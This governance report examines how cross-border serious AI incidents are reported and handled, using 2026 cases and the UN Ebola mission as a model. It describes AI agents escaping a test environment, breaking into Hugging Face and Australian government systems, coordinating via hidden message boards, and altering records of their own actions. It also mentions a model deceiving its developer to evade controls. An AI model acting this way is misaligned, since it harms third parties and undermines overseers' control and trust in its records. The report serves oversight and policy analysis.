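# Temporary International Bodies for Responding to Serious AI Incidents

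## What counts as a serious AI incident, and who responds to one today?

A temporary international body is a mission, team or centre that governments or an international organisation create for one emergency and intend to close when its task is done. It has its own head, staff and money, and a mandate that defines what it may do, where, for how long and under whose authority. The United Nations created one for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014, and states have created others to investigate chemical attacks and air disasters. As of early December 2026, none is known to have been created for artificial intelligence.

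When an AI emergency affects several countries, governments can also turn to standing institutions, which are permanent organisations such as the World Health Organization. These already have staff, contacts and some legal powers when the emergency begins. But they were usually set up to deal with other dangers, so an AI incident may fall outside their powers or into a gap between the powers of two institutions.

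A third option is for existing institutions to respond under a protocol agreed in advance, without creating a new organisation. The protocol sets out who calls whom, who leads and what information they share, and a decision known as activation starts it. Chatham House (2026), the London institute for international affairs, suspects that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too severe. By then an emergency will probably be under way, and that is a bad time to negotiate. An organisation can start its own protocol once a crisis touches its mandate, without the diplomatic agreement that a treaty needs. Chatham House gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of large economies and whose crisis arrangements could extend to a financial shock set off by AI.

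The options can overlap because a procedure may lead to a temporary body, and a standing institution may host one. Whether a new body is worth creating depends on what kind of event governments want it for and how much existing institutions could do on their own.

### Incident, emergency and crisis

Nguyen's *What is an artificial intelligence crisis and what does it mean to prepare for one?* (2025), written for the policy nonprofit The Future Society, distinguishes AI incidents from emergencies and crises. It proposes preparedness for crises as a goal of AI governance, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues' *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). An older work of disaster research, *Agent-Based Decision Support System to Prevent and Manage Risk Situations* (2009), defines an emergency as a serious and unexpected situation that demands immediate action because it may threaten life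 or the environment. In the same work, a crisis is a turning point marked mainly by uncertainty, and every crisis includes some element of emergency.

The terms "serious incident", "emergency" and "crisis" describe different features of an AI event. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient dies, that is a serious incident, but there may be no emergency left if the hospital has already switched the system off. If an AI agent has broken into hospital networks in three countries and is still spreading, that is an emergency even if nobody has yet been harmed. It becomes a crisis when the authorities cannot tell which model is responsible, where else it is running or whether their usual measures will stop it.

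Urgency and uncertainty create the need for a joint response, and the death toll is only a rough guide to either, so the three terms do not form a scale of harm. There is also no agreed point at which one term stops applying and the next begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

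Definitions of a serious AI incident vary widely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reserves "emergency" for near-catastrophes in which an AI system helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or escapes its makers' control and gathers resources for itself. The minimum scale is dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The paper also describes guidelines for generative AI services that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025. These cover much less severe events as well, sorting security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

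The word "incident" is hardly more settled. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records a closed discussion in December 2025 among 36 experts from 12 countries, who kept disagreeing about whether an incident requires proven damage or can be a near miss. They also kept disagreeing about whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as its makers intended, such as fraud with deepfakes, or only accidents and malfunctions, and whether to include diffuse effects on society, such as job losses from automation, or only discrete events.

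For the design of an emergency response, the disagreement over near misses matters more than the one over intent. Misuse and malfunction need different remedies later, but in the first hours responders often cannot tell them apart and have to contain the damage either way. For much the same reason, Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their test for international escalation. But a definition that requires damage excludes a model that has escaped and done nothing yet, although this may be the only time when containment is easy.

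Diffuse harm is the hardest case for a temporary body. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. They call such harm a "standing condition", with no clear beginning or point of resolution. A body that must close when its task is done would have no obvious closing date. Such harm seems to belong with permanent regulators, whatever its total size, unless a sudden jump in its rate makes it more like an outbreak.

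### What developers must report

The EU AI Act has the broadest of the statutory definitions. Under Article 3(49) a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
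- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough. There is no minimum number of victims and no requirement that the harm cross a border.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". An incident can qualify under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, counts only if it leads to actual harm, and loss of control over a model counts only if people are harmed. Gomez and colleagues point out that only one trigger in SB 53 doesn't require confirmed harm, which is when a model deceives its own developer to get around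 the developer's controls.

They object to both laws on this point. When a model gives someone usable help with a biological weapon, or when its weights leak, the developer may see the event but never the harm that follows, because the harm happens outside its systems. The people who could observe the harm do not know about the leak. International health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case. A similar list for AI would have to be short, because too many automatic triggers would overwhelm the recipients with reports. Dangerous help from a chatbot is also much harder to recognise than smallpox.

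Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both of California's numerical thresholds. The European wording covers more incidents but is harder to apply, because developers have no agreed measure of "serious harm" to health and cannot easily tell from their own data whether fundamental rights have been breached. Both laws also treat incidents individually. At the peak of one episode, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image alone might rank as a moderate harm, but Gomez and colleagues rate the total as severe or worse.

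The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a separate document published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues note that providers that don't sign it must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether through theft or by the model copying itself out. In that respect, it comes closer to an early warning than the Act's definition of a serious incident does.

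| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in medical devices or hiring | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
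| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

The EU is still phasing in the rules for high-risk systems. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

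Every recipient in the third column belongs to a state or to the EU. Within the EU, national authorities pass reports of serious incidents on to the European Commission, but SB 53 has no similar requirement to tell foreign governments. If a Californian company's model disabled a port in Brazil, the company might have to inform the Californian authorities within a day, while the Brazilian authorities would have to rely on the company volunteering the information, a diplomatic call, or the news. According to The Future Society, incidents still surface mainly through journalism, social media and litigation. Investigators who hear of an incident often cannot establish which system was involved or how it had been modified, and confidentiality clauses commonly prevent the developer and the firm that deployed the system from seeing each other's data.

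### Who can act across borders

National computer emergency teams have the most practice at responding to incidents. Most countries have at least one, under names such as CERT or CSIRT, and the teams routinely exchange technical warnings across borders. They take reports from companies and public bodies. In the EU, operators of essential services must send a first warning of a significant cyber incident to their national team or another competent authority within 24 hours. The teams analyse attacks and help victims recover, but the power to give orders normally lies with a regulator or the police. Some teams have also begun to work on AI. China's national team, CNCERT, jointly published the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that lists loss of human control as a risk. These teams can probably handle a good part of an AI incident that looks like a cyberattack, but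 they can offer much less help in working out why a model behaved as it did.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute, is not a regulator and gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. After an incident, an institute like this can advise its own government and, if the developer cooperates, examine the model. It has no general right to receive incident reports, and it cannot order a company to withdraw anything. The institutes founded an international network in November 2024, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members run joint tests and try to agree on how to measure what models can do, but the network has no mandate to investigate an incident or direct a response. In an emergency, it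 would be most useful for the contacts its members already have with one another.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception to this pattern of advice without authority. It receives reports about the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the provider and evaluate the model, and the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since most leading developers want to sell in Europe, these powers have effects well beyond Europe. But they apply only to providers and the European market, so the Office cannot search a data centre in Asia or instruct another government. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

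At the United Nations, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports the Secretary-General and coordinates digital policy. It does not run a reporting system for AI incidents and cannot compel anyone to do anything. Chatham House suggests that it "could develop" protocols for cross-border AI incidents. No such protocols exist yet, but the office is a plausible home for them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses evidence and informs governments. It can work fairly quickly. In September 2026 it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the brief came after the incident had ended, and the panel has no power to demand logs or interview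 staff.

Only the UN Security Council could in principle bind every state. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, which has a veto, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Military AI has a separate forum at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes plans only for discussion and voluntary guidelines.

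*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud servers. It asks who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Suppose the developer is Californian and the servers are in a country outside the EU. The developer would probably notice first. If nobody has been hurt, SB 53 requires a report only if the model deceived its developer to escape, and the developer then has 15 days to file it. The AI Office might not be entitled to a report, because an unreleased model may not be on the European market. The host country's computer emergency team could call the cloud company, but local law would determine whether anyone could force the company to switch off the servers.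 The British institute might know more than anyone about how such a model behaves, but it could help only if invited.

Each participant can contribute to a response, but none is responsible for running all of it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents, which appears to be correct. That doesn't mean the world needs one, since computer emergency teams deal with cross-border attacks every week without a central body directing them.

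Mengesha and colleagues offer some early evidence on where this informal approach might stop working. They rated government capabilities against a range of crisis scenarios and asked, among other things, whether a government could use each capability in time without special preparation. Existing institutions could supply several of the capabilities at short notice in biological and cyber scenarios, but mostly could not in scenarios involving loss of control or AI helping a small group seize power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would defeat the response. These numbers deserve little weight on their own because the research team did the rating itself, covered 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. The pattern is still plausible, since states have had decades to prepare for epidemics and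 hackers.

### Arrangements still being built

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel came with a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

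It is unclear how far the channel has progressed. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow deal on AI incidents, while the ABC News report of 20 October describes a proposal for an alert system covering AI issues that could threaten national security. Even if it works as planned, an alert system would only let each government warn the other. It would not give either government the right to inspect a laboratory or tell a company what to do. A warning could still matter a great deal, because many of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and either government might mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Other countries would benefit indirectly, since they would learn of an incident only if Washington or Beijing chose to tell them.

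Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a wider and looser scheme, a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures across borders. He suggested it at a virtual leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted on 28 October 2026. Under the plan outlined in EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether a larger arrangement is workable.

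The pilot would take reports from governments, businesses and other users of AI, whereas most information on frontier AI safety now comes from developers. This would address a weakness in the reporting laws, since users often see consequences that developers do not. The pilot would also cover near misses and events that no existing law makes reportable. Wong compared it to aviation, where reviewing incidents and near misses has helped to raise safety standards. The comparison makes a voluntary scheme look somewhat stronger than it is, because international aviation rules require states to investigate accidents and serious incidents. A company that has suffered an embarrassing failure has little reason to volunteer the details, and Wong's condition that any exchange respect security and commercial sensitivities gives it an excuse to withhold them.

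The pilot would also collect and share information without assigning anyone to act on it. Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would continue the talks on AI safety and security. They set no timetable and did not say in their joint statement that the pilot had been accepted.

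## How were the cross-border AI incidents of 2026 handled?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world store and share AI models. Nobody had told the agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to attack an outside organisation. Hugging Face detected its breach within days. The Australian government learned of its breach after 83 days, from an OpenAI email that went unread for a day and a half.

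### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills in what was supposed to be a closed environment. They got onto the internet and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
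| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal server offline; tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |
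| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI had a chance to stop the incident much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Even after the alert of 5 July, the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

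Each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own network logs, while Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did on its servers. They linked the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it had seen an attacker take them.

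Everyone who investigated in those first weeks either worked for one of the two companies or came at OpenAI's invitation. Hugging Face wrote its own technical postmortem (Fortune, 2026) and reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. Their analysis runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which excludes both earlier alerts and OpenAI's entire response.

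Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that OpenAI also let the investigators quote only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. Simon works at Microsoft Security and used to study how people communicate in disasters. He compares the agents to a crowd that has lost its phone network and improvises with whatever channel is left. Human crowds in that situation correct false rumours fairly well if they can check them, but badly otherwise. Simon could not establish how often the agents challenged one another's mistakes, because the full transcripts are sealed.

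The transcripts are not entirely reliable either, because agents altered the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of those that METR and Redwood examined. Any later investigator would therefore need to check the transcripts against server logs from both companies.

### The Medicare breach

The agent in the Australian case had the harmless task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

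OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It then waited four weeks before emailing Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

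Detection therefore took up to 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email, and OpenAI's decision to wait accounted for at least 29. The Australian government then added more than a week's delay.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had thought of it as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell.

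Services Australia could examine its own servers on its own authority, and the government later set up a task force, but both depended on what OpenAI chose to share about the agent's actions. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. By then the government suspected that three other systems might be affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites.

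OpenAI apologised and made several admissions at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman declined to attend. A parliamentary summons has little practical force against a person or a server in California. The government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

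### What other authorities could find out

OpenAI's account of its initial response to the Hugging Face breach names companies, lawyers and consultants, but no government. However, European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's AI Office could only engage informally at that point. Its power to compel answers began on 2 August, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

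The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about the safety and monitoring of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the break-ins, because it considered the information they had volunteered insufficient. Among other things, it asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Commission was still seeking this basic information nearly three months after the attack.

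*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that the AI Office has opened an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson quoted in the Bloomberg report said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings might start in December or January.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the break-ins. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the exemption ends when a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The facts do not settle the dispute, because a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but a version of GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and customers could already use the commercial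 version of that model.

In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, as Fischer and Presta note, and the main computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an industry-wide probe on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports that this probe began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so it can't simply be a response to that disclosure. The commission can demand documents and testimony from American companies, which potentially makes it the best-placed of all these investigators,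 but it has no general duty to share its findings with Canberra or Brussels.

The UN scientific panel's brief of 21 September found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping pace with the agents, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together outside the laboratory. The brief gives the same figures as METR and Redwood, about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, so the panel seems to have relied on an investigation that OpenAI had requested and limited. The brief still gave governments a common interpretation of the incident, but probably few new facts.

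### Other breaches during tests

Other companies had similar incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It disclosed them on 30 July, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. According to Fischer and Presta, Google didn't tell the public for nearly two months, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, has listed Meta among the companies with such incidents.

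In another case involving OpenAI, thousands of the company's agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to exchange answers and tips from May to early July. Four outside researchers reconstructed this from the wiki's public record, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls it the first such report since the new powers took effect.

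Outsiders could reconstruct the wiki case because the agents had left public traces. In other cases, they mostly have to rely on a company's account of what it found in its own records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a comparable Australian case. That may well be true, but the Australian government cannot independently check it.

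### Did company-led disclosure work well enough?

The Hugging Face breach is the strongest argument for leaving disclosure to companies and the investigators they invite. Within seven weeks of the attack, the public had nearly 130 pages of analysis, including the embarrassing fact that staff had let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI had shut down the research model that did most of the damage and told the maker of the flawed software what to fix. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the company's first announcement (2026). An international team would be unlikely to have moved faster, and would probably have wanted to hire the same experts.

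But Hugging Face had detected the attack and gone public before OpenAI knew it was involved, so OpenAI had no say in whether the breach was disclosed. In the Medicare case, where disclosure was up to OpenAI, the company waited a month before writing to a public inbox. The agents in both cases ran on OpenAI's own computers, so it could stop them without anyone's help. The outside review of the Hugging Face breach was independent only within limits that OpenAI had set. Security advisers at the research firm IANS complain in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

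Company-led disclosure was enough to contain the Hugging Face breach and explain most of how it happened. But it is a poor way to establish whether the company should have prevented the breach, since OpenAI did not ask the outside investigators to examine the weeks of missed warnings.

### What should companies have to report?

Fischer and Presta object that companies now decide how, when and what to report. They say none of the known break-ins clearly meets the definition of a critical safety incident in American state laws. The Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside the EU's definition of a serious incident too, since it led to none of the four results listed in the AI Act. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

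OpenAI's original reason for waiting is partly understandable, because a notice sent on the first day may be wrong and there were many to send. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. However, Kwon himself now says it is better to notify with partial information. When another agent broke into a New South Wales government system in the autumn, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm during a test.

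OpenAI has promised to draft standards for when and how to disclose such incidents. The Next Web asks whether these will set a threshold for misbehaviour that does no damage, as on the German wiki. One workable trigger for disclosure would be any unauthorised access to somebody else's system, regardless of harm. A company can usually detect the access before it knows what the agent took, and the system's owner needs to know right away. The full report could follow weeks later. This rule would not cover an agent that misbehaves entirely inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in June, so those cases would need a separate test.

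### Which failures could a temporary body have repaired?

The worst failure in both cases was detection. OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May and June but didn't understand them, and neither it nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. A temporary body could not have helped, because governments would create it only after someone had noticed an emergency. The solution is better monitoring inside the companies and on the systems their AI might affect.

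Faster reporting to the right people would have been enough to prevent the notification failure in Australia. A duty to alert the owner and the national cyber authority within two days would have removed about four weeks of delay after OpenAI documented the incident. The prime minister's office also would not have had to wait for a warning to be passed up from a public inbox.

Coordination failed less badly, as OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations within a day once they compared what they had. Existing security channels can connect related investigations in this way, and they also handle attacks in which people use AI as a tool. For example, when hackers with AI-enabled tools stole Canadian government data in late November, Canada's cybersecurity agency worked on the repairs with domestic and international partners, according to The Straits Times' *Carney says hackers breached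 some Canadian government data*.

A temporary body might have helped most by getting access to evidence. Each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified knows what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI can see the whole list. Australia, the EU and the United States have been questioning the company separately. A joint team could have pooled their records and asked for one full account, including the weeks that METR and Redwood were not asked to examine. But it would have needed OpenAI's consent or the backing of American law, and by late July there was no longer an emergency to manage. Such an investigation can take months, so a permanent body could do it just as well.

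## What happened when the UN created a temporary mission for Ebola?

In September 2014 the United Nations created the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) to help end an Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It was the UN's first emergency health mission, and it closed after ten months. Most people who investigated the AI break-ins of 2026 did so afterwards, whereas UNMEER had to organise a response while the epidemic was still growing. It was effective at coordinating governments and UN agencies at a senior level, but much less effective at running field operations.

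### Why the UN did not rely on existing institutions

The epidemic began in December 2013. For months, national health workers, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a few aid groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières fought it with too few people and beds. Confirmed, probable and suspected cases rose from 528 on 18 June 2014 to 5,335 on 14 September, according to *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017), a report from the International Peace Institute. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone alone could have 550,000 cases by mid-January, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting. The eventual toll for the whole region was far lower, at 28,638 cases and 11,316 deaths.

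WHO had the medical expertise and formally led the response, but it did not have the staff, transport or money for an outbreak of this size. Its estimated funding need rose from $71 million to $600 million between early August and early September, and donors did not meet these appeals until later in the year. Foreign aid workers were also reluctant to go, because for months nobody arranged with Western governments to evacuate them if they fell ill.

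The humanitarian agencies had their own procedure for very large emergencies. Their joint committee, the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, can declare a "level-three" emergency, its highest category, which brings in more staff and senior leadership. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) then deploys many more people. The committee never declared a level-three emergency for Ebola. According to United Nations (2016), the Secretary-General's review of the mission, the committee's members debated how to classify the crisis and whether aid agencies already stretched by several level-three emergencies were the right ones to respond.

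WHO saw the outbreak primarily as a health crisis. Other agencies thought the crisis was much broader, since schools were closing, food was running short and public order was breaking down, but they lacked the medical knowledge to lead. In August the committee left WHO in charge. WHO has its own governing assembly and does not report to the Secretary-General. Lupel and Snyder conclude that the UN had no mechanism for a health crisis that also affected security and development.

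### From an appeal to a mission in three weeks

| Date (2014) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert |
| 12 August | Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appoints David Nabarro to coordinate the UN's work on Ebola |
| 29 August | The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone ask the UN to coordinate international support |
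| 17 September | Ban proposes a mission in letters to the General Assembly and the Security Council |
| 18 September | The Security Council adopts resolution 2177, which calls the outbreak a threat to international peace and security |
| 19 September | The General Assembly adopts resolution 69/1, and Ban establishes the mission |

The Security Council supported the response politically, but it did not create the mission, and its resolution does not mention UNMEER. The resolution asked governments to send help and lift travel restrictions. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) reports that about 130 countries co-sponsored it, a number the American representative called the highest ever. The next day the General Assembly welcomed Ban's plan and asked him to carry it out promptly. Ban told advance teams to be in Ghana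 and the three affected countries by 22 September, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Establishment of Ebola Emergency Response Mission* (2014).

Ban could move this quickly because the Assembly approved the mission before anyone had worked out the details. The Assembly's budget advisers noted that he had given no cost estimate before the vote and his staff had not had time for a thorough analysis (United Nations, 2014). They recommended letting him commit up to $49.9 million until the end of the year while they waited for a proper budget.

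The mission came three weeks after the presidents' appeal and six weeks after WHO's declaration. Most of the delay had come earlier, while the epidemic grew for months under arrangements too small for it. The UN acted quickly in those last three weeks partly because the governments of all three countries had asked for help and both UN votes were unanimous. If a dangerous AI system were running in a country whose government didn't want outsiders involved, an appeal from its neighbours would not have the same effect.

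### What the mission was supposed to do

Ban's proposal, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), gave the mission a single purpose, to work with others to stop the outbreak. It also set out six principles:

1. Reinforce the leadership of governments.
2. Deliver rapid results on the ground.
3. Work closely with organisations outside the UN.
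4. Adapt the response to the needs of each country.
5. Confirm that WHO leads on all health issues.
6. Set benchmarks for the transition after the emergency, and strengthen existing systems.

A Special Representative of the Secretary-General headed the mission from Accra, Ghana, and reported directly to Ban. The first was Anthony Banbury, a senior official from the UN department that supports field operations. An Ebola crisis manager ran the office in each of the three affected countries. Nabarro, by then the Special Envoy on Ebola, worked alongside the mission on strategy and fundraising. The first staffing plan had 283 posts, including 93 in Accra and 52 in each affected country. The rest were mainly in support offices in New York and Uganda. The mission could open offices elsewhere if a government asked, and it did so in Mali.

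Ban put the headquarters outside the affected countries because airlines had stopped flying there and staff feared infection. Ghana was also practical because it had a UN World Food Programme depot and flights into the region. But the location kept the mission's leaders away from the people they were supposed to coordinate. Participants in all three round tables the UN later held for its review agreed that the Accra headquarters should have been considerably smaller relative to the country offices.

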